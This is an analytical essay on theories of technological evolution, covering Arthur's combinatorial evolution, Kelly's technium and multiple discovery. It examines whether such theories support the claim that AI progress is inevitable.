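# Theories of technological evolution and the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped

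## How new technologies arise from old ones: Arthur's theory

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. The underlying question, an old one, is whether technology develops by a logic of its own, so that existing devices and methods largely determine what comes next, whatever anyone wants. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the writer Kevin Kelly have each proposed such a logic, which Kelly applies to the "technium", his name for the self-reinforcing system of technologies and culture. Similar reasoning is now used to support the claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever governments or companies decide. That claim usually combines four others: that someone will invent a given technology, that it will come at a certain time, that people will adopt it widely, and that they ought to hurry it along. An argument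 for one of these may not support the other three.

Arthur's theory deals mostly with the first. He developed it after years of studying path dependence, the way early events, including accidents, limit which options remain practical later. That earlier work is in some tension with a determinist reading of the theory.

The theory has forerunners. The novelist Samuel Butler called for a theory of evolution for machines within four years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, as Arthur recounts in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009). Arthur's *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (2016) quotes the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in 1922 that a society with more equipment has more to invent with, and that nobody could have invented the streetcar from the material culture of the last ice age.

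### Parts, phenomena and needs

In Arthur's theory, which he calls combinatorial evolution, people build new technologies from existing ones, and the results then serve as parts for later technologies. Arthur defines a technology as a means to a human purpose, which includes methods and algorithms as well as machines. Each part of a technology is a means to some narrower purpose, so it is a technology too. The Global Positioning System, one of Arthur's examples, finds a location by timing radio signals between a receiver and four or more satellites at known positions. It combines satellites, atomic clocks, transmitters, receivers and computing chips, all of which existed before it.

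Recombining old parts cannot explain every new technology, because the parts of stone tools could never be rearranged into a magnetic resonance scanner. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, adds a second source. People sometimes use existing instruments to capture a newly discovered natural phenomenon, and the captured effect becomes a new building block. Radar, for example, uses the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves. Engineers could use this effect only because they already had high-frequency transmitters, circuits and receivers, so even this new building block depended on older equipment.

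People keep a combination if it meets a need better or more cheaply than what they have. A new technology also creates new needs and can remove old ones. When the car displaced the horse, for example, it removed much of the need for carriage makers and blacksmiths.

Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from the 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, traces one component through about four decades. Lee de Forest wanted a better way to detect radio signals, so he added a third electrode to a vacuum tube in the hope of amplifying weak ones, but the tube did not amplify them. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, built a working amplifier by combining the tube with standard components, apparently a case of multiple discovery (the same invention made independently by two or more people or groups). A slightly different arrangement produced an oscillator,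 which generated pure radio waves and made modern transmitters and then broadcasting possible. The tube also worked as a switch in another circuit, and engineers built logic circuits from such switches and early computers from the logic circuits.

Arthur argues that all technologies come from existing technologies, without exception. He includes even penicillin, whose effect Alexander Fleming found in a mould, because turning that effect into a drug took existing biochemical processes for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. But he concedes that deciding which enabling methods count as "parents" is partly a matter of taste. If every tool used in manufacture counts, the rule is hard to disprove. In *An -ology of technology*, a 2010 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Dan Gordon asked whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other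 technologies, and what new predictions the theory offers.

Earlier theorists followed Darwin in holding that designers produce variants, the better ones survive, and small differences accumulate. Arthur accepts this for technologies that already exist, such as the helicopter and the mobile phone, but rejects it as an account of how new kinds begin. On this view, small improvements to the piston aero engine could never produce a jet engine. The builders of the jet needed compressors, gas turbines and precise machine tools, which they put together around a different principle. Arthur (2019) repeats in *Combinatorial evolution* that radically new technologies "spring from combining or integrating earlier technologies". Inventors still try variants and discard most of them. Arthur objects only to gradual accumulation as the source of novelty, and grants that combination also happens in biology,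 as when bacteria share genes.

### An experiment with logic circuits

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak, of the FujiXerox laboratory in Palo Alto, ran such a process on a computer to find out whether it could build anything complicated. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a small artificial world whose technologies are logic circuits, devices that turn input bits into output bits. Circuits suit the purpose because a truth table, which lists the outputs for every possible input, specifies exactly what each one does.

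The program starts with a single part, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wires together between 2 and 12 parts at random and compares the resulting circuit with a list of needed functions: negation, several kinds of AND and OR, comparisons of numbers, and addition of numbers up to eight bits long. Most circuits match none of them. If a new circuit comes closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit does, or performs the same function as an existing circuit with fewer basic parts, the program adds it to the available parts as a single component.

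In the paper's basic design, 250,000 steps produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder. Arthur and Polak also tested a streamlined design, with a shorter list of needs chosen to help build adders, which reached an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. These figures are more reliable than those in the popular version in the 2009 book, which Arthur reprints in *An Experiment in Evolution*. There he does not separate the two designs and describes 8-bit adders appearing in several runs of about 250,000 steps.

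Luck cannot explain either result. More than 10<sup>177,554</sup> different functions have 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and only one of them adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. The program reached it by first building simpler circuits that met simpler needs. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which sums two bits and a carried bit, from the shorter list, the program failed to produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

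Different runs invented circuits in different orders, and some circuits never appeared in some runs. Negation is a simpler function than implication ("if A, then B"), yet implication sometimes came first, and later circuits then relied on it heavily until more efficient parts replaced it. Occasionally a 2-bit adder appeared before the full adder. Simple circuits tended to precede complex ones, but the order of invention had little else in common across runs. Timing also varied. With the general list of needs, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder.

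The experimenters set the direction by writing the list of needs, and when they changed the list, they changed what appeared and how soon. A narrow list led quickly to particular complex circuits but left a small library of parts, while a broad list took longer to reach those circuits and left a larger library. A process that depends this much on what somebody wants is not autonomous in the determinist's sense. But in a real economy, technologies also create new needs, which call for further technologies. Arthur and Polak's fixed list left out this loop, the feature that would most help the determinist's case.

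Gordon, in the Issues in Science and Technology review, dismissed "proof by simulation" in general. He also guessed that the program never got much beyond 8-bit adders, but its list of needs stopped at eight bits. Arthur and Polak found a more serious limit in their own tests. When they replaced the orderly needs with randomly chosen truth tables, the program often failed to meet them. Stepping stones work when complicated things are made of simple things in repeating patterns, as adders are. How much of real technology is like that is an open question.

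The number of inventors matters too. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, reran a modified version with one, two, four or eight agents drawing on a shared stock of circuits. No lone agent completed the list of 16 goals in 100,000 rounds, while every group of eight completed it in between 37,000 and 77,000. Larger groups invented faster, but the gain was less than proportional to their size, and inventions came in bursts separated by long plateaus.

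### Why combination can accelerate, and what holds it back

Ten parts allow 1,013 different combinations of two or more. (There are 2<sup>10</sup> ways to include or leave out each part, minus the ten single parts and the empty set.) Twenty parts allow 1,048,555, about a thousand times as many. Counting different arrangements of the same parts would make both numbers larger.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from an equation for growth of this kind:

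$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \alpha_1 M_t + \alpha_2 \binom{M_t}{2} + \alpha_3 \binom{M_t}{3} + \cdots$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of distinct goods at time $t$, so the left side is the number of new goods in one step. On the right, a bracket with $i$ at the bottom is the number of ways to combine $i$ of the existing goods, and $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of those combinations that yields a useful new good in one step. The terms continue up to the one combination that includes every good. The fractions shrink as $i$ grows, because a working combination of five goods is harder to find than a working pair.

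In an example, Steel and colleagues start with ten goods and set $\alpha_i$ to $0.01^i$, so that in each step one good in a hundred gives rise to a modified version, one pair in ten thousand gives rise to something new, and so on. The sum reduces to $1.01^{M_t} - 1$, which is roughly one new good every ten steps with ten goods, 1.7 per step with a hundred, and about 144 per step with five hundred. The number of goods barely grows for a long time and then shoots up. In a version that includes chance, it becomes infinite after an average of about 242 time units, which suggests that the equation leaves something out.

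The basic model doesn't let goods disappear, but Steel and colleagues also ran a version in which each good had a 1% chance of disappearing at each step. The number of goods grew explosively in seven of ten simulated histories, and the other three died out. Either outcome remained possible until a history reached about a hundred goods.

Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, test a combinatorial model against two thousand years of world GDP and against US patents. They conclude that the industrial take-off of about 250 years ago was inevitable once the process had begun. A good fit is not enough to support that conclusion. In Steel and colleagues' version of the model, an explosion is certain if goods never vanish, but does not occur in some histories if they can. The inevitability therefore depends on that assumption. Steel and colleagues also acknowledge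 that an ordinary growth process could produce the same GDP curve if its rate had risen over a century or two for outside reasons, such as mass production and international transport. Moreover, $M_t$ is only a count of goods, so it does not indicate whether the steam engine, or any other particular good, is among them.

The other omission is the cost of turning a possible combination into an invention. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, included this cost in an economic model in which people make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. While ideas are few, a society can afford to investigate all of them, and the supply of ideas limits growth. Later there are more combinations than the available money and labour can develop, and growth comes to depend on how much a society spends on turning ideas into usable form. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*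 illustrates the limit by assuming that each combination costs $1 million to try. Trying all the combinations of ten parts would then cost about $1 billion, and trying all those of twenty would cost more than $1 trillion. Jones, an economist who builds on Weitzman, likewise treats the stock of possible recipes as practically infinite and research as the slow process of evaluating them.

Weitzman's limit matters more to the question of autonomy than the explosion of possible combinations does. If money and skilled attention are the scarce inputs, the people who allocate them strongly influence which technologies get developed, or at least which get developed soon.

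Patent records show that inventors have been selective in which combinations they try. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 through the codes that examiners use to classify what is new in each invention. About 77% of the patents had two or more codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. After about 1870, new codes appeared much more slowly, while patents and new combinations kept growing together. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one, a ratio that held for most of the two centuries. Inventors tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations the codes allowed, and they reused favourite ones far more often than a random search would.

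This is good evidence that inventions, at least patented ones, usually arise by combination. It is weaker evidence that new building blocks have become rare, because patent examiners create the codes, and part of the slowdown in new codes may come from how they classify inventions.

### How far Arthur goes

In the book Arthur writes that "technology creates itself out of itself", and he calls it autopoietic, or self-producing, a term he borrows from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. He says this holds if we "bracket human activity and take it as given". Without that condition, the statement would sound fully deterministic. He compares technology to a coral reef, which builds itself through the activity of small organisms, and adds that technology has no consciousness and does not use people for its own purposes.

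In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox, wanted computers to print images, which the line printers of the day could not do. The laser, the computer and the copying machine already existed, but combining them took more work. Starkweather considered several principles and chose to draw the image onto a copier drum with a laser. He then had to find ways to modulate the beam, sweep it quickly with a mirror and cope with misaligned mirror facets. Other inventions came about quite differently. Arthur's *The structure of invention* (2007) contrasts lone inventors with rival groups, and huge programmes with low-budget ones, and notes that the process appears to have no universal features.

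Arthur's claim that technology creates itself does not imply that nobody can stop it. The claim applies only while people keep inventing, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if they stopped inventing in some field.

Arthur is closer to the determinists on the other half of the definition, whether technology shapes society. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he describes economies as forming around their technologies, such as railways, and treats technology as the driving force of social change, although the chain still begins with a human need. Gordon thinks this leaves out too much, because class, politics and purchasing power help to explain why anti-ageing creams attract more development than cheap mosquito nets, while the inner workings of technology do not.

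Arthur argues that all future technologies will descend from present ones, but that nobody can specify their form in advance. Even among existing technologies, small accidents can determine which one wins. Arthur's 1989 paper, whose abstract appears in Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009), concerns technologies that improve as more people adopt them. When two of these compete, "insignificant events may by chance give one of them an initial advantage". The leader then improves faster, attracts more adopters and may shut the other out, an outcome known as lock-in. In Arthur's example, an island with no traffic law gets its first cars, which have steering wheels in the middle. After six months and some crashes, everyone drives on the same side, but no one could have predicted which side.

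Because of lock-in, a technology that is certain to be invented may still lose to a rival. The claim that someone will sooner or later make a working version of a technology (inevitable invention) is therefore weaker than the claim that it will come into dominant use whatever people choose (inevitable adoption).

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly's test of inevitability is whether history, run again, would produce the same inventions in roughly the same order. Arthur's 2009 book concludes that it would not. If chance had brought technologies in a different order, Arthur argues, people would have built different things from them, and a passage quoted by the blog Blind Electric Ray extends the point to the order in which people uncovered natural phenomena. The book's account of the circuit experiment is less clear-cut. The same simple circuits emerged in each run, but in a different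 sequence. The complex ones often had different parts, and each run left different complex needs unmet. Arthur illustrates this with bronze and iron. Had iron come first, people would have made the same artefacts, such as axes, out of iron.

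## Kelly's technium and what he thinks is inevitable

Arthur leaves open what people will build next, but Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that much of it is settled in outline. He argued this in essays on his blog and then in the 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. In a talk on the day of the book's launch, transcribed under the same title (Kelly and Myers, 2010), he said that a mobile phone needs about a thousand other technologies, which depend on one another. He calls this network the technium, and he includes in it anything that people produce with their minds, such as machines, stories and films, as well as the people who make them. He thinks that the technium has a slight but growing autonomy.

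When Kelly says that technology "wants" something, he means that it tends in a certain direction, as a plant leans towards light without knowing that it does. Toolmakers began with a general-purpose hammer and later made special ones for breaking bone or pounding wood. Kelly sees the same trend towards specialisation in living bodies, which have gone from one type of cell to about 250. His other trends include growing complexity, diversity, ubiquity and sentience. He traces these trends back to the Big Bang, partly by comparing how much energy flows each second through a gram of different things. The flow is greater in a sunflower than in the sun, greater still in an animal, and highest of the four in a computer chip.

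Arthur's combinatorial evolution explains where new technologies come from but doesn't give them a direction. Kelly adds one, and he thinks it is good. He argues that people can use any new technology for harm, but that it also gives them a choice they didn't have before, which makes the overall effect slightly good. In his view, a surplus of good over harm of a tenth of a percent a year is enough, because it compounds. Over a thousand years, that rate would multiply the stock of good things by about 2.7. In *Protopia* (2026), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly puts the surplus at one or two percent. Even one percent would multiply the stock by about 21,000 over the same period. He points to long-run gains in health, safety and literacy, but he doesn't derive either rate from them.

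Kelly concludes that people have a duty to increase the amount of technology in the world. He says the world would have lost Mozart's genius if Mozart had lived before the piano and the symphony, and that it is losing other geniuses now because they lack the right tools. This argument for speeding up technology does not follow from inevitability. If anything, the two ideas are in tension, since a duty to hasten inventions makes sense only if people can affect when they arrive.

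### Three forces

Kelly is less of a determinist than his title suggests. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a blog essay from about 2009, he describes three forces that together shape technology. The first is the laws of physics and how large systems organise themselves, which favour some forms of technology over others. A society must control fire before it can work metal, and it needs metalworking before electricity. The second is the momentum of past technology, much like Arthur's path dependence. Air conditioning, for instance, arrived in an America that already had highways, and together they encouraged suburbs in the hot South. Kelly argues that air conditioning would have had different effects in a society without cars. The third is human choice, in both what individuals use and what policies societies adopt.

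He compares the three to genes, upbringing and decisions in a person's life. Adolescence is inevitable, he writes, but pimples are not.

Kelly thinks physics and structure determine the general kind of technology that appears, but not its particular form. *Progression of the Inevitable* treats the incandescent electric bulb as inevitable, but not one with a coiled filament of carbonised bamboo. He also considers telephones inevitable, but not the iPhone. In his view, electrification had to happen in some form, but the type of current, the voltage, the patent rules and the business model were open, and early choices about these later affected how the internet developed.

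An invention is safer to call inevitable when it is described broadly, because a description like "some way of getting light from electricity" rules out very little. Kelly accepts that the details often matter more to people than the part that was bound to happen. One of his examples is radio, where it makes a large difference whether a society shares the spectrum or lets a few owners hoard it.

### The picture phone

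At the 1964 World's Fair in New York, Kelly saw a working picture phone at the AT&T pavilion. An artist had sketched one in 1878, two years after the telephone was patented, and the German post office had demonstrated prototypes in 1938. AT&T put commercial versions in New York phone booths after the fair, but never had more than about 500 paying subscribers and cancelled the product ten years later. By 2009 Kelly could talk to his daughter in Shanghai by video for free, but he wrote that such calls had still not become common, even in his own family.

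Kelly distinguishes between the inevitability of a technology's invention and that of its adoption. He considers the first trivial, since some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything that can be built, including jetpacks and cats that glow in the dark. In the stronger sense, a technology is inevitable only if the choices of billions of people cannot divert its momentum. By 2009 the picture phone had been invented several times but not widely adopted, so it was inevitable only in the weaker sense.

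Kelly suggested that video calling might prove "more inevitable over a 50-year span". Video calls have since become routine, which supports his suggestion. But no number of failures can disprove a claim without a deadline, and a company deciding whether to install video-call booths needed to know in which decade people would start using them.

He applies the distinction to a list of technologies that were controversial or already in prototype. He thinks the power to clone a human will grow, but people may decline to use it. Similarly, he expects a male contraceptive to become available, though it may never become common. He does not consider transcontinental magnetic trains inevitable. He makes the stronger claim that biometric identification will spread and cars will become more robotic, and that people can choose only the terms on which this happens.

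Kelly admits that nobody could prove any of this without rerunning history. He instead offers three kinds of evidence: rates of progress that hold steady when people try to change them, similar sequences of invention on continents with little or no contact, and the frequency of multiple discovery. This evidence bears on whether and when people invent things, but it does little to show that they must then adopt them.

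### An old idea with a darker history

The belief that technology runs itself is much older than the word technium, as Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, complains at length in *e-Salvation* (The New Republic, 2011). Nineteenth-century German writers used the word *Technik* for the arts of material production as a whole, and many of them set it against culture. The French thinker Jacques Ellul later argued that *technique* had become autonomous and that a technological morality was replacing the natural one. The political theorist Langdon Winner traced this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Morozov writes that most of the thinkers in it found the prospect of autonomous technology terrifying. Kelly agrees that technology is autonomous but fears it much less.

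Ellul and Winner also bear on what "inevitable" means. Kelly quotes Ellul as saying that technology follows an unavoidable path largely because people "have abdicated their essential role". If so, people could end the inevitability. Winner describes Sámi reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region who chose to replace dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. The change reshaped the ecological and social relationships on which their culture depended, which the herders had neither chosen nor intended. Kelly attributes such consequences to the larger course of the technium, and they are also a reason to examine a machine more closely before adopting it.

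Kelly can answer that an old idea may still be true, and Morozov grants that Kelly's bibliography acknowledges its age. The political part of the complaint is harder to answer. Morozov asks whether technology "wants" children to mine cobalt for phone batteries, or whether certain businesses require it. The blog Early Indications (2010) similarly notes that states have driven much technical innovation for war, from muskets with interchangeable parts to nuclear weapons. Kelly could count all of this as human choice, but then he needs a way to tell a tendency of the system from the same few companies and governments repeatedly making the same choice, which may explain some of what looks like such a tendency.

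### How Kelly picks out the inevitable

Kelly judges a technology to be more inevitable the more it advances the long-run trends of the technium. But he finds those trends in organisms and technologies that have already lasted, and he treats lasting as a by-product of inevitability, so his reasoning is close to circular.

The test can also support conflicting conclusions. Kelly calls mechanised farming inevitable partly because it increased energy efficiency, complexity and specialisation. He then suggests that small local farms, perhaps worked by robots, are the more likely next stage, because industrial farming depends on too few crops and so lacks diversity. He doesn't say how much weight each trend carries, so a supporter of either kind of farm could use the test to argue for it.

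Kelly could avoid this circularity by fixing the trends from past data, scoring new technologies in advance and waiting for the results. His list of technologies for the next fifty years comes close to this, but he says that its entries are too specific to forecast, that he doesn't intend them as predictions and that more than one is probably "dead wrong".

Kelly's trends rest on a disputed reading of biology. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, rejects Kelly's idea that evolution strives for outcomes such as complexity and beauty. Collins, in *Kelly’s What Technology Wants*, points out that feathers and the human brain have each appeared only once, and concludes that without repeatable evolution the argument for a direction in technology has no solid basis. Kelly's best biological evidence is convergence.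 He says that eyes evolved independently about thirty times and venomous stings about twenty. Convergence shows that physics makes some solutions good ones, but not that life as a whole is heading anywhere. Since life began with single cells, even undirected change would have produced some organisms more complex than the first.

Kelly's safest reply is to drop the argument from biology and rely on the history of technology, where his three kinds of evidence come from. He would keep much of the case for inevitable invention, but he would lose the unbroken line from the Big Bang, which is his main reason for expecting these particular trends to continue.

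It is also unclear which trends these are. The 2009 essay lists twelve, but the historian David Nye, reviewing the book in American Scientist (2011), counts thirteen. The book adds emergence, freedom and mutualism and drops two of the earlier trends. Nye finds the list arbitrary and doubts that its items fit together, since more structure and specialisation need not bring more freedom. He writes that one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to dominate or eliminate human beings. Kelly has wavered even on complexity. In the book he bet that most technology would stay simple, but when Cooperman (2023) asked him in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* whether he still thought so, he replied that the world was moving towards devices too complex for any one person to understand.

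Nye also warns that people who believe in inevitable progress will see little point in regulation. Kelly draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that if everyone is going to have their genome sequenced, schools can start teaching genetics and legislators can prepare. He also thinks a harmful technology may only be misapplied. DDT did great damage when farmers sprayed it over cotton fields, but small amounts around houses prevent malaria. Joseph Reagle's 2010 review, also titled *What Technology Wants*, describes Kelly's resulting policy, which is to try a new idea immediately, keep assessing it and correct harm quickly. Kelly admires the caution of the Amish but thinks humanity as a whole can't wait 50 or 100 years to see how others fare. His policy suits harms that people can notice and reverse, but it offers much less protection against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

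### Many minds, and gardening

Kelly has long resisted the more sweeping forecasts about AI. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he disagreed with a panel of nine experts who all said that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he insists on speaking of AIs in the plural, because people already build many kinds, none of which thinks like a human, and he expects thousands more. He would regulate them the way governments regulate machines, with different rules for aeroplanes, toasters and X-ray equipment.

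In the same essay, Kelly says "we have time", for two reasons. The first was that machine intelligence had improved very slowly. That didn't hold up, and in *Conscious or Not*, a 2026 essay, he describes AI systems as "getting better by the month". The second, which rapid progress in the models does not refute, was that organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to redesign their work around it, as they did for electric motors and telephones. He estimated that absorbing the AI of 2025 would take five to ten years even if progress stopped.

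Kelly also expects control of AI to spread out. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* (2026), he writes that AI is probably more centralised now than it will ever be again, because only a few organisations can afford the largest systems. He estimates that the cost of a given capability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, the cost of training a new model, which he puts at half a billion dollars today, would fall to between $500 and $3,500 in ten years. Individuals could then train and own a model as good as today's best. This assumes that the trend lasts a decade, and large companies would have better models by then. Kelly concedes that owners of the cheap model would be stuck with old AI, but thinks a local device will soon be good enough for 99% of most jobs. He presents personal AI partly as a hope, and says he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or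 four.

*Swarm Intelligence*, from October 2026, describes a world fifty years ahead in which vast numbers of small AIs work together in the background and no company or government controls the whole system. Kelly compares managing it to gardening. People would isolate systems, limit their permissions, deploy many different kinds and encourage those that behave well, much as they govern cities and markets. He doesn't expect anyone to understand every internal mechanism. He also lists dangers, including sudden collapse, parasitic agents and harm for which nobody is clearly responsible. Someone would need the authority to isolate and restrict systems, but Kelly says little about who would hold it if no institution is in charge.

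Kelly most clearly concedes a role for human choice when he discusses what AI systems "want". In *AIs Want to Be Honest* (2026), he argues that large language models have developed a bias towards truth, a pattern they tend to return to. He says this "was not inevitable", since such a system could have settled into many other patterns, and that teams of engineers and philosophers worked to produce this one.

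Kelly is just as careful about dates. He thinks it is inevitable that someone could eventually build a machine that plays basketball better than any human, but he has bet the writer Craig Mod a round of gelato that robots won't beat the best professionals by 2040.

Kelly thinks people cannot stop the arrival of intelligent machines, and that some of these machines will inevitably have a form of consciousness. Someone who believes that AI's whole course is fixed can cite him on both points, but he leaves open who will own the systems, what values their builders will give them and how people will use them.

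## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

Since nobody can rerun history, Kelly's case for a fixed order depends on multiple discovery, inventions made on separate continents and steady rates of progress. Parts of this case now appear in arguments about AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) cites simultaneous discoveries and isolated civilisations as evidence that the tech tree, the network in which each technology needs certain earlier ones, "is discovered, not forged". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which wants to automate all work.

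Inventions have prerequisites. People had to grind lenses before they could build a telescope. But prerequisites fix the order only within a single line of descent. If two lines have ten inventions each, and every invention needs only the one before it in its own line, there are 184,756 ways to interleave them. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago applies this point to computer security, arguing that nothing in principle requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Arthur and Polak's circuits also appeared in different orders from run to run. Evidence for a fixed course therefore has to show more than that some inventions depend on others.

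### Discoveries made more than once

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, although nobody can know this in advance. The best-known case is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, and the companies behind the two men fought over the rights until 1879, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts.

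The sociologist Robert Merton went further and called multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern". He thought that discoveries made only once, rather than multiple ones, need explaining, and that the explanation is often that a second researcher heard the news and gave up. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described doing this in 1949, when he noticed others following the same line and moved on to something else. This surely happens, but if every solitary discovery is treated as one that others would have made had they not stopped, no list of discoveries could be evidence against Merton's thesis.

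The psychologist Dean Simonton found a way to get more out of the lists, by counting how many people had made each discovery. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, he combined Ogburn and Thomas's cases with others to reach 1,546. The numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more finders followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare and independent chance events produce. If each possible discovery has $m$ finders on average, the share with exactly $k$ finders is

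$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

With an average of one finder, 37% of possible discoveries have no finder at all, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Among the discoveries that somebody does make, about 42% are then multiples. A long list of multiples can therefore coexist with a great many misses. Other averages give a different balance:

| Average number of finders | Nobody | One finder | Two or more |
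|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Discovery is nearly certain only when the average is three or more, and solitary discoveries are then uncommon. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that the Poisson curve predicts almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concludes that technical and scientific advance is largely indeterminate, and that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures". This implies an average well below three. Kelly uses the same curve to argue that individual discoverers are interchangeable. Simonton agrees that luck counts against the great-genius theory, but he thinks it counts just as much against social determinism. In a later study of 579 multiples, he found the most support for chance, followed by the idea that discoveries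 come from the spirit of the times.

Simonton's estimate of failures is an extrapolation, since discoveries that were never made can't be counted. A determinist could also reply that a later generation can still make a discovery that an earlier one missed. And a single average hides large differences, because far more people look for some things than for others.

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous cases show only that multiple discovery is possible, so he looks for research that comes closer to a census. In a 1966 survey, 63% of scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were halfway done on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared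 databank before publication, which lets researchers see who was working on the same thing. The rate of multiple discovery there was 2.9%.

The figure from patents is lower. Until 2013 the US patent office held proceedings to decide which of two applicants had invented something first, and Clancy calculates that these involved about 0.02% of successful applications. Kelly cites a study of such disputes in which both sides had working models within a year of each other in 70% of cases. The two findings are compatible, since few inventors end up in a priority dispute but those who do have usually invented the same thing at about the same time.

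Clancy then asks how soon somebody else would have made a discovery if its author had dropped it. If the chance that another researcher publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea he tries a rate of 10% a year, which cuts the chance of a 20-year gap to 12%. The 10% is only illustrative, but there is good evidence that the rate is higher for important ideas. The most popular group of proteins in the databank attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that many researchers could make the central discoveries but few would make the peripheral ones, and that the discoveries most dependent on a single researcher are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

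His estimates assume a constant chance of rediscovery, which may not hold. Periods of isolation offer a check. During the First World War, when scientists on the two sides lost access to each other's journals, the topics of their papers grew less alike each year. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

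Prerequisites can also go unused. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technological predecessors were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Barnett and colleagues say that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible, citing GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available. By then several rich companies were looking for better language models, and Clancy's evidence suggests that having people look for an invention matters as much as having its prerequisites.

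### One formula, six teams

Describing an invention broadly, as Kelly describes the light bulb, also lets more people count as its inventors. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted where astronomers would find Neptune in 1846, but they had calculated different orbits that happened to meet at the right place that year.

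The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that fewer people share an idea as it becomes more specific. Tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention. Fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it, one in ten of those work out the practical details, and one in ten of those get a design that works for long. Usually only one person gets the invention adopted. These numbers are guesses, but they explain how an inventor can feel unoriginal, because so many others had the idea, and also alone, because so few got it to work.

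Spencer Weart's study of wartime nuclear research shows that the details of a shared discovery can matter. Six teams (three American, one French, one German and one Soviet), working in secret from one another, derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. A Japanese group came close. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable at that time. Yet the teams wrote it differently and emphasised different factors. Four treated it as theory and mostly ignored it, while two built it into their experiments, including one that was part of the project that made the atomic bomb.

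The secrecy makes this a better test than most, but the teams had learned the same pre-war physics, including the discovery of fission, which its discoverers had published before the war began. The case is evidence that trained physicists with that knowledge and a strong military motive would find the formula. It is much weaker evidence about who would use it, or when.

### Separate continents

Kelly turns to prehistory to find societies that did not share a starting point. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia and in a region covering East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 means identical orders. He and a librarian, Michelle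 McGinnis, later did the same with 83 pre-industrial inventions, such as the loom and the sundial, and again found similar sequences.

The correlations are high partly because the list includes only innovations that arose in all three regions. Anything that one region invented and the others never did could not lower the figure. Kelly's correlations therefore measure whether societies that invented the same things did so in a similar order, not whether societies invent the same things.

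Obvious prerequisites explain some of the rest. People need blades before they can make axes, and thread before they can make cloth. Kelly's more interesting examples have no obvious explanation. He says rock art always comes before sewing, and pottery before metalwork. Pottery may still be a prerequisite for metalwork, since potters had practice with very hot fires.

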